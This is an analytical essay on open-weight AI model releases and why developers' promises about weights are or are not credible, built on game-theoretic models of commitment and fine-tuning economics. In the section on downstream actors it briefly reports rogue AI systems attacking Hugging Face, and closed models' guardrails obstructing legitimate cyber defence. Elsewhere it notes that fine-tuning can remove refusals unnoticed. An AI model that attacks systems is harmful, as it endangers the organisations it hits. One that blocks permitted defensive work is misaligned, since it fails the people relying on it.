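# Open-weight model releases and the credibility of developers' promises

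## What do developers promise about model weights, and to whom?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Moonshot AI in Beijing publishes such models, as do Amazon, IBM and NVIDIA in the United States, and many firms and researchers build on them. Developers also say publicly that the weights will be released by a certain date, that they will stay free to use, or that the model refuses dangerous requests. Other people plan around those statements. A firm may delay signing with a competing developer because a better model's weights are due next month, or spend six months adapting a model in reliance on its licence. Whether that is wise depends on what the developer will later want to do and what it will still be able to do, since it cannot take back weights it has published.

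### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

A language model is basically a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever the user types. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this at enormous scale. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The result is a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter.

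Someone who has the file can run the model without sending any data to its developer, and can also study, copy and change it. Anyone can download Amazon's open-weight model Ergo or Moonshot AI's K3, but not everyone has the hardware to run them. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives four of NVIDIA's GB300 processors as the minimum for the most compressed version of Ergo, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerator chips for K3.

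Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, and produces a derivative of the original. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights as the rest of its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change.

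Most commercial AI models are closed. Customers use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay with the developer. Some developers also sell fine-tuning this way, but they run the training themselves and keep the resulting model. For its first days, Kimi K3 was available only through an API. Moonshot was already selling access in mid-July, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out at the time that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until the weights came out.

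Full open source requires the weights, the training code, information about the training data, and a licence with no limits on use. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's Llama models fall short on code and licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A user who has only the weights can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and will probably rely on the original developer for the next version.

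### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that nearly all of the year's largest and best-performing open-weight models came from Chinese companies, with NVIDIA's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare exceptions. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Amazon joined the non-Chinese developers on December 1 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

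Open-weight models now trail closed models by months. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at 337 points, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best closed model at that point, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind on release.

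Other measures give similar results; Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. These figures don't show a steady convergence, though. Raschka's figure was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The method also leaves out models that closed laboratories have built but not released. Still, a firm that waits for open weights gives up roughly two to six months of progress, little enough that a promise to release weights next month can change what the firm does today.

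### Why publication cannot be undone

If a developer finds a serious flaw in a closed model a month after release, it replaces the version behind the API and every customer gets the repaired one. If the model is open-weight, the developer can delete the download page and upload a corrected version.

Bengio and colleagues describe deleting weights from sites such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, as a significant barrier to casual misusers. But deletion doesn't affect copies on private disks or copies already uploaded elsewhere, and a determined person will find one. The corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A firm that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new ones, and may well decide not to. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old weights. In the document that accompanied gpt-oss, its open-weight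 models of August 2025, OpenAI conceded that attackers could retrain the models for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

Holding weights back is reversible in a way that publishing them is not. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019, then released it nine months later, and no developer can make the opposite trip. (The loss of control can also make a promise easier to believe, since nobody has to trust a developer for a file they already hold.)

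### Six kinds of promise

Because the developer's power over the model drops so sharply on the day of publication, it matters when each promise falls due.

The simplest promise is the release promise, in which a developer says it will publish particular or future weights. For example, Moonshot wrote on its K3 launch page, "The full model weights will be released by July 27, 2026." A release promise is due at publication, and anyone can check whether it was met on time. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page set up for the download, ran a countdown and showed 230 users waiting. Moonshot's promise gave a date but no terms. The weights were released on that date, under what The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* described as a custom licence rather than a standard open-source one.

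The availability promise is that published weights will stay usable on stated terms. It applies from publication onward and has no end date. The model licence that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April grants "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable license", subject to the licence's other conditions. This is about as strong as licence language gets. Moonshot's licence for K3 gives users broad rights to run, modify and sell the model, but it does not contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable".

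In a maintenance promise, which also falls due after publication, the developer says it will keep supplying fixes, updates or support. IBM writes in *Foundation model lifecycle* that "Foundation models that are built by IBM are continuously updated and improved." The page concerns models that IBM hosts in its own product, watsonx.ai, where old versions are eventually removed. In another edition of the page, IBM guarantees that they will stay available for at least 90 days after an update. A downloaded copy of the weights never expires, but nobody has promised to repair it. Moonshot's licence disclaims everything and supplies K3 "as is". NVIDIA has offered downloaders slightly more, though as an aim rather than a commitment. It said in December 2025 that it aims to give developers clearer expectations about long-term support, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

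Safeguard promises are statements that a model refuses, or cannot do, certain harmful things. IBM makes the first kind of promise in *Granite trust, safety and security*: "Granite language models are aligned according to a safety policy and risk taxonomy". Moonshot makes the second kind. It removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and according to company figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 81% on a test of hacking problems, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Both promises describe the model as the developer uploads it, and neither company can guarantee how it will behave after others modify it.

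In a use-restriction promise, the developer forbids certain uses and promises to enforce the ban. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* notes that Amazon attaches an acceptable use policy to Ergo. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* is more specific. If a company sells access to models as a service, and it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year, "the Licensee must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use. The written duty falls on the user, while the developer makes a mostly unspoken threat to pursue anyone who ignores it. The developer has to act on that threat after publication, whenever someone breaks the terms.

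The remaining kind of promise is the withholding promise, that the developer will not publish the weights if the model is too dangerous. It applies only while the weights are private. RedMonk quotes a spring 2026 description of Meta's closed model Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing." This decision covered one model and set no test for the next, and Meta later promised to open Spark after all. A more useful promise would fix the danger level in advance. OpenAI came closer to that with gpt-oss. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's statement that the larger model, as released, stays below its "High" capability thresholds, which cover biological and chemical risk among other things. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to cause harm, to see how far an attacker could push it. The outside evaluator METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about those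 tests, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

### Who acts on these promises

Anyone who uses or modifies weights that someone else trained is a downstream actor, and different downstream actors listen for different things.

Application firms build products on top of a model. Many of them move towards open weights because of cost. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Privacy is another reason, and Amazon pitches Ergo as a way to keep prompts, code and data away from outside providers, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Once these firms have built on a model, they most need it to stay available and maintained. They also care about release dates when choosing a supplier. NVIDIA's Kari Briski told reporters, in remarks carried by Gizmodo, that people building applications can't rely on a model with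 a single release and no road map. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge, while only 17% named poor model performance.

Hosting companies run other people's weights on their own machines and charge for access. Amazon began offering gpt-oss to its cloud customers in August 2025 and presented it as a wider choice of models. Demand for hosting can be large because developers run short of computers. Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions three days after launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Hosts want the right to sell access on terms that won't change. Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 required big commercial users only to display the model's name, while the K3 licence added the separate agreement for large hosts. Internal use is exempt from that clause, so a bank running K3 for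 its own staff can ignore it, but it determines whether a large host can run a business selling access to K3.

Rival developers also read these announcements. They can build derivatives from published weights, but their own customers may prefer the cheap alternative those weights provide. Rivals may also distil a model, which means training another model on its answers, and RedMonk attributes American developers' growing reluctance to publish partly to fear of this. Rivals also limit what a promise to withhold weights can achieve. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

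Researchers want weights they can inspect and test, ideally with data and documentation. They also want the same version to stay available so that others can repeat their work, and they treat promises about safeguards as claims to check. Some people defending against cyberattacks would prefer weaker safeguards. RedMonk recounts that when rogue OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company turned to closed frontier models for help. Their guardrails hindered its defense, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

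Developers make no promises to misusers, but misusers respond to the same releases. They want a capable model with safeguards that are easy to remove, and they may also study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Use restrictions probably deter few of them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with its models anyway. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards out, which suggests that safeguards can work as promised for most people who download a model and still fail against the few they were meant to stop.

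## What makes a promise credible to someone who moves second?

A promise is credible if its maker will still want, or be forced, to keep it when the time comes. If a developer says in July that it will release weights in August, a firm that might use them has to plan in July. The developer makes its final decision in August, after seeing what the firm did. Economists developed methods for judging the credibility of such promises by studying rival manufacturers, wage bargaining and central banks, and these methods apply to model weights with little change.

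### Solving a game from its end

In a sequential game, players move in turn and the later ones see what the earlier ones did. The player who moves first is the leader and the one who responds is the follower. These games are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 analysed one in which two firms decide how much to produce. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) defines a version in which one leader publicly commits to a strategy and several followers then respond both to it and to one another. That is closer to a developer with thousands of downloaders, but two players are enough to show how credibility works.

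Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, a firm that expects its rival to make q units earns the most by making (12 − q)/2. Both firms' expectations are correct only when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. This is called the Cournot outcome, after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot.

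Now let one firm fix its output first, for good. To find its best choice, start with whoever moves last and work backwards, a method called backward induction. If the leader makes L units, the follower's best reply is (12 − L)/2. The leader knows this, so it knows that every unit it adds will push the follower to drop half a unit. The leader's earnings come to L × (12 − L)/2, which is largest when L is 6. The follower makes 3 and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18, two more than before, and the follower earns only 9. (A credible commitment is not necessarily good news for the person who believes it.)

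A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own plan alone. This test is too weak for sequential games. For example, the follower might warn the leader, "If you make more than 4, I'll produce until the price is zero." If the leader believes this, it makes 4, both firms earn 16, and neither has a reason to change its plan. But if the leader made 6 anyway, the follower would back down, because it could earn 9 by doing so and would earn nothing by carrying out the threat.

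Reinhard Selten's 1965 refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, removes such bluffs. It requires every player's plan to be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that ordinary Nash equilibria may rest on threats or promises that would never be carried out, because such equilibria require good choices only along the path that play actually takes. In the output game, Selten's test leaves only 6 and 3.

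### Why a free announcement fails

The leader earned 18 because it could not change its output later. Suppose instead that it only announces an output of 6, and the follower believes it and makes 3. The leader's best output is then 4.5, which raises the price to 4.5 and its earnings to 20.25.

| Situation | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
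| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Leader cannot change its 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Leader revises after seeing 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

The follower can do this arithmetic too. If it expects the leader to make 4.5, it will make 3.75, and the leader's best reply is then 4.125. Repeating this reasoning brings both outputs toward 4. So the follower doesn't believe the announcement, and the leader earns 16, which is 2 less than it would earn if it couldn't revise its output.

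This assumes that neither firm fixes its output before the other does. If the follower had to fix its output while the announcer could still change its own, the follower would in effect be the leader and would make 6, because the advantage goes to the firm that moves first, even if the other spoke first.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given past decisions and given that later choices will follow the same rule. The best plan overall often fails this test, which economists call time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. If people build there anyway, the best remaining option is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government then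 pays for the dams. A firm policy of never protecting the area would have kept it empty, but without a law against building, nobody believes that policy.

Their patent example is closer to a software developer's position. The prospect of a patent encourages people to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely. A government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel patents as soon as inventions appeared, and inventors would expect this.

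In both cases, the problem can arise even when the promise is sincere and whoever makes it is thinking ahead. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in their model is not short-sighted, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) points out that the problem doesn't depend on conflicting aims or unforeseen shocks. By the time the government acts, people and firms have already made their decisions, so it no longer considers how its policy might influence them. A developer could likewise be entirely sincere when it makes its promise in July. Once firms have waited for its weights and turned down a competitor, the promise has already influenced their choices, and the developer needs some other reason to publish in August.

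The gap between 6 and 4 has a counterpart in machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictive models that change the behaviour they predict, such as a bank's credit model that leads applicants to alter their payment habits. Retraining repeatedly on the new behaviour can produce a stable model, but a different model would generally perform best once people had reacted to it. A bank using that better model would move away from it by retraining.

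### What talk can do by itself

Announcements may still convey some information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much information can pass through cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. In their model, one side knows a fact, the other acts on what it hears, and their interests differ somewhat.

Suppose a developer privately knows how ready its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A downstream firm wants its preparations to match that number, while the developer wants them to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the firm's actual preparations and the level that side wants. If the firm took exact figures at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each, so the firm can't trust exact figures.

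The firm can trust a vaguer report, in which the developer says only "early" for anything below 0.3 or "well advanced" for anything above it. The firm then prepares for the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "early" and 0.65 for "well advanced". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the firm to prepare for 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which one it gets. Below 0.3 the developer prefers the lower response and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. With this much difference in interests, the firm can believe reports that use at most two categories. If the difference reaches 0.25, the firm can learn nothing from what the developer says.

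A rough road map can therefore deserve more trust than an exact one, provided the two sides want nearly the same thing. But this applies to reports of what a developer already knows. A developer that promises to do something later can report its present intentions honestly and still change them.

### How to bind oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises the option of breaking a promise.

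In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is useless if the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. His claim that he won't go higher is now true, and he only has to show the seller the bet.

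The output game shows how large such a penalty must be. If the follower believes the announcement and makes 3, the leader gains 2.25 by abandoning its output of 6, so any larger penalty is enough to prevent that. If the follower doubts the announcement and makes 4, the leader earns 12 by sticking to 6 and 16 by abandoning it, so the penalty must exceed 4. With a penalty between 2.25 and 4, the leader sticks to 6 if the follower believes it will and abandons 6 if the follower doubts it, so a company that is already trusted needs a weaker commitment device than a newcomer does.

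As Schelling also saw, bets and contracts can be undone. The seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, and a contractual penalty is weaker the easier it is to renegotiate. Physical acts don't have this problem. Schelling's best-known example is the commander who burns the bridges behind his own troops. Businesses can make milder commitments of this kind. The 2005 account by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit on firms that build an expensive plant with low running costs. Total costs per unit may go up, but once the plant exists the firm will want to use it heavily, and competitors who see it hold back.

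Schelling uses "promise" to mean a commitment to the other party in a bargain. Such commitments depend on institutions more than on physical acts like burning a bridge. He notes that companies have the legal privilege of being sued, which allows them to make promises. Without it, nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them.

The wording of a promise also affects its credibility. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement when the time comes to carry it out, because any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for post-war Europe, said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. This plan was not very plausible, because the agency had never settled the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

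Vagueness reduces what the leader earns in the output game. Suppose the leader promises only to make between 5 and 7 units. Once the follower has moved, the leader will want to make as little as the range allows, so the follower treats the promise as 5 and makes 3.5. The leader earns 17.5, which is more than the 16 it would earn with no commitment but less than the 18 it would earn by committing to exactly 6. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier prove in *The Limits of Commitment* that a leader who can choose among neighbouring ranges like this always ends up between the Cournot and Stackelberg results. With more irregular sets of options, it can earn less than the lowest amount it would earn with no commitment. A downstream firm told that a model will be released "in the coming months" should probably plan for the last of those months.

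### What the follower can see

The buyer's bet would have achieved nothing if the seller had not known about it. It is hard to say how clearly the other side must see a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the first move can wipe out the leader's advantage.

A simplified output game shows why. The leader can produce either 6 or 4 units, and the follower either 3 or 4. Each cell lists the leader's earnings first, then the follower's.

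| | Follower makes 3 | Follower makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| Leader makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

The follower now sees a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in a hundred. Suppose the follower is certain the leader will make 6. If the report says 4, the follower assumes the report is an error and still makes 3. The leader could then switch to 4 without the follower reacting, and earn 20, so the follower's certainty was mistaken. If the follower is instead certain the leader will make 4, it makes 4 whatever the report says, and the leader's best choice is also 4. This Cournot outcome, where both make 4, is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

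Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on that last condition. If players may randomise, there is also an equilibrium very close to Stackelberg's. With the numbers above, the leader makes 6 in it 99% of the time. A report of "4" is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower responds to it with 3 about 49% of the time. The leader earns 17.97 on average, so the noise barely lowers its payoff. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a theory of how players select among equilibria, which picks this one.

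Laboratory evidence mostly supports the reply. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students in Berlin play a similar two-by-two game for money, with a new partner in each of five rounds. When reports of the leader's action were wrong 1% of the time, 13 of 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session at that error rate, 9 of 11 leaders chose it by the end. Followers mostly believed the reports. They answered only 16 of the 212 reports of the Stackelberg action as Bagwell's equilibrium requires.

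Those students, though, could learn from several rounds of feedback. Under heavy noise, their first-round play looked much like Bagwell's prediction, and a firm deciding whether to rely on a new developer is in a similar position to a first-round player. Theory doesn't settle how people learn, either. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several models of learning and imitation. Only one always led to the Stackelberg outcome, and in typical cases the players ended up at the Cournot outcome.

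A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games even a small observation cost leads fully rational players to the same outcome as if the move were invisible. A follower who is already sure what the leader did won't pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to hold to the costly action. Commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also keep its value among rational players, in contests where the follower chooses how much precision to pay for. Morgan and Vardy's result probably depends too much on its assumptions to predict how real firms behave. I would draw only the modest practical lesson, which Schelling had already drawn, that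 a developer that wants people to rely on its commitment should make the commitment easy to check.

### The tests applied to the six promises

The credibility of any promise about model weights depends on whether the developer can reverse its action, whether those who move second can see that action, and who loses if the developer breaks its word.

| Promise | Can the developer reverse course? | Can followers see what it does? | Who loses if it breaks the promise? |
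|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Freely before publication, never after it | Yes, on the due date | Firms that waited |
| Availability | It cannot recall copies, but it may contest the right to use them | Mostly, since licence terms are public | Firms and hosts that built on the model |
| Maintenance | At any time | Slowly, since an abandoned fix looks like a late one | Users left with faulty copies |
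| Safeguard | Not for copies already downloaded, though others can undo the safeguard | Partly, by testing | Mostly victims of misuse |
| Use restriction | At any time, by not enforcing it | Rarely, since most use is private | People harmed by the forbidden use, and competitors who obey |
| Withholding | At any time, and then permanently | A breach is obvious, but the danger assessment is not | The public |

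Publishing weights does well on the first two questions, whether an action is irreversible and whether followers can see it. Anyone can confirm the release by downloading the file, so the noise Bagwell describes is hardly a problem. A statement about future conduct can be reversed, and followers can see only the words because the conduct hasn't happened yet. Until July 27, nothing physical stopped Moonshot from changing its mind about releasing K3's weights.

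A promise to withhold weights is hard to make credible, because a developer that withholds them one month can still release them the next. To bind itself, the developer would need something outside the model, such as a law or a penalty.

With safeguards, the developer moves first and the person who modifies the model moves last. Even a developer that keeps its promise can't bind what that person does, and the models of fine-tuning in the next section assume this order. Followers also can't observe some safeguards directly. With K3.1 Pro, for example, outsiders mainly see test scores, which only imperfectly reflect what Moonshot removed from the training data.

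Use restrictions are threats, and they have the same weakness as the follower's warning in the output game. Suing a violator costs money after the harm has happened, so a user will consider whether the developer would still find it worthwhile. The developer might find it worthwhile to sue a large hosting company that owes fees, but it would usually have little to gain from suing an anonymous misuser in another country.

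In most rows of the table, the people who would lose from a broken promise don't decide whether it is kept. Breaking it may still hurt a developer's reputation, which matters if the developer expects to ask for trust again. Otherwise someone needs the power to penalise the developer, and licences often limit that power, which is the opposite of what Schelling recommends. By supplying K3 "as is", Moonshot removes much of users' ability to sue it over faults, and so loses one way to make any promise of maintenance believable. NVIDIA's "irrevocable" licence, by contrast, gives users a term they can cite in court if the company later tries to withdraw permission.

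## What do leader and follower models predict about fine-tuning?

The two firms in the output game were rivals, and each lost when the other produced more. A developer and a firm that fine-tunes its AI model are closer to business partners, since both earn more when the finished product is better. But they still disagree about how to split the work and the money. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models that disagreement, and a 2025 sequel also lets the developer choose how open its model will be.

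### Sharing revenue before doing the work

The game has a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field, such as law. A single number stands for how well the model performs there, and in the simplest version the product's revenue equals that number. Play has three steps:

1. The two sides bargain over d, the fraction of revenue that goes to the developer. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.
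2. The developer builds a model with performance a0 and pays for it.
3. The specialist sees a0, decides how much performance to add, and pays for that.

Suppose that building or adding an amount x costs x². The marginal cost is then 2x, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

The specialist moves last, so we solve for its choice first. It keeps 1 − d of every unit of revenue, so it improves the model until the marginal cost of improvement, 2x, equals 1 − d. It therefore adds (1 − d)/2. The developer knows this and does the same calculation with its own share, d, so it builds d/2.

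| Developer's share d | Developer builds | Specialist adds | Final performance | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

At d = 0.5, for example, each side gets 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. Final performance is the same in every row, but the two sides together earn the most at an even split, because the same total improvement costs least when they share the work equally. A single company would earn more than the two partners combined. It would invest 0.5 at each stage, reach a performance of 1 and earn 0.5, while the partners together earn at most 0.375. Both partners invest too little because each pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only part of the revenue.

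The developer gains nothing here from moving first. In the output game, a leader that produced more made its follower produce less, but this specialist adds (1 − d)/2 whatever the developer has built, because in the cost formula the cost of an improvement doesn't depend on where it starts. The specialist's effort depends only on the share it expects to keep.

### Why a developer might take less than everything

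With equal costs, a developer that could dictate the share would take all of it. It would give up some of it if the specialist could improve the model more cheaply. Suppose the specialist's costs are half as high, so that adding x costs x²/2. The specialist then adds 1 − d, where d is the developer's share. If the developer keeps everything, it still earns 0.25. If it takes two thirds, it builds 1/3 and the specialist adds another 1/3, so the developer earns 0.333 and the specialist earns 0.167.

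Laufer and colleagues give a general rule: if the developer's cost multiplier is c0 and the specialist's is a lower c1, the developer's preferred share is c0/(2c0 − c1). This share falls towards a minimum of one half as the specialist's costs approach zero. They compare the arrangement to Apple letting outside developers write iPhone apps and splitting the app revenue with them. When the specialist has the higher costs, the specialist, rather than the developer, would willingly give up a share.

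Any share between the two sides' favourites is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other share would help one side without hurting the other. In the example, shares from zero to two thirds qualify, and a developer that pushed for 80% would make both sides poorer. Economists use bargaining rules to pick one point in that range. The best known, John Nash's, maximises the product of the two sides' gains and gives an even split when their costs are equal. Laufer and colleagues found that Nash's rule and two others lead to some sharing even when one side's costs are far higher. These rules describe reasonable compromises, but nothing in the game forces real companies to reach them.

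### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

A widely used model has many specialists, which Laufer and colleagues sort into three types. A contributor improves the model before selling a product based on it, a free-rider sells it as it is, and an abstainer stays out. Despite the name, a free-rider still pays the developer its share. One example is a hosting company that sells access to an unmodified model.

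A firm's type depends mostly on whether its share of the revenue from the unmodified model would cover its fixed costs, such as integration and legal checks, and whether the first small improvement would bring in more than it costs. If both are true, the firm contributes. If only the first is true, it free-rides, and if neither is true, it abstains. The theorem assumes that a firm's profit has a single peak as it invests more, which rules out cases where a small investment loses money but a larger one is profitable.

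In this example, the base model has performance 1 and the specialist keeps half the revenue. The invented firms below pay a fixed cost, plus a rate for each improvement that rises from its starting level as they improve the model more.

| Firm | Fixed cost | Starting cost per unit of improvement | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal software maker | 0.1 | 0.2 | Contributes |
| Hosting company | 0.1 | 0.8 | Free-rides |
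| Small clinic | 0.7 | 0.8 | Abstains |
| Tax adviser | 0.51 | 0.2 | Uncertain from the two tests |

The tax adviser would lose 0.01 on the unmodified model, but the first improvements would add more revenue than cost, so the adviser has to work out its profit at the best level of improvement. If an improvement of x costs 0.51 + 0.2x + x², an improvement of 0.15 turns the loss into a profit of 0.0125, and the adviser contributes. If the fixed cost were 0.7 instead of 0.51, no amount of improvement would make contributing profitable.

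A firm's type also depends on the developer's terms. If the developer's share rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the legal software maker keeps only 0.15 of each unit of revenue. That still covers its fixed cost of 0.1 but no longer pays for improvements, so it becomes a free-rider. If the share rises to 0.95, it leaves. A developer that counts only its customers would miss the first effect of worse terms, because the legal software maker would stop improving the product before it stopped being a customer.

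A developer that lets anyone use its weights free of charge has in effect set d to 0. In the first table, the developer builds nothing at d = 0, so the original game can't explain why anyone publishes weights for free.

### Adding openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, deal with this by giving the developer another reward. Their game begins with a finished base model of performance a0. The developer and the specialist first bargain over d. The developer then chooses an openness level w between 0 (nothing is released) and 1 (everything is public and free of restrictions), and the specialist improves the model. Paid API access is near 0, and open-weight models are higher on the scale.

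Openness changes three things for the specialist. It pays the developer only d(1 − w) of the revenue, because a developer can't charge for what it gives away. Improvements get cheaper, since adding x costs x²/w. But the specialist must also run more of the model on its own machines, at a cost of cw for each unit of performance. Its best final performance is

a0 + w(1 − d(1 − w) − cw)/2.

With a0 = 1, d = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a specialist using a half-open model (w = 0.5) keeps 0.75 of the revenue and pays 0.05 in running costs, which leaves 0.70 per unit. Multiplying by w and dividing by 2 gives an improvement of 0.175 and a final performance of 1.175. With a fully open model (w = 1), the specialist keeps all the revenue, pays 0.1 in running costs and reaches a performance of 1.45. At w = 0.1, performance reaches only 1.027.

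As the developer makes its model more open, it loses fees but spends less on hosting and gains reputation, which Qiu and colleagues count as a fixed fraction of the final performance. Opening also costs the developer a0 × w for documentation and managing the risks of an open release. The table shows the developer's earnings with d and c as before and a generous reputation rate of 0.5.

| Base performance | Almost closed | Half open | Fully open |
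|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | −0.275 |

The developer opens the weak model completely and keeps the strong one closed. A specialist adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model, whether the base is weak or strong. That gain is most of the weak model's final performance, and keeping the model closed would give it up to protect tiny fees. The strong model already earns good fees without any help, and opening it costs ten times as much.

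This result depends heavily on the cost of opening. Without that cost, the developer of the strong model would earn 0.725 by opening fully, so it would also open. The result returns if the reputation rate is only 0.1, because opening then earns 0.145, compared with 0.40 from fees. The game therefore predicts that strong models stay closed where opening is expensive or where reputation is worth much less than fees, and neither condition clearly holds for every developer.

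Qiu and colleagues compare their prediction with data on models released up to December 2024. Google's Gemini had the highest user rating of the models they scored, and 92% of its components were closed. Pythia, which was fully open, rated far lower. Closed models were also several months ahead of open-weight ones. The comparison is a little rough because they list Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models as closed, although both companies published the weights. If these were relabelled, the best closed model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would still be about six months ahead of DeepSeek v3, the open-weight model that nearly matched it.

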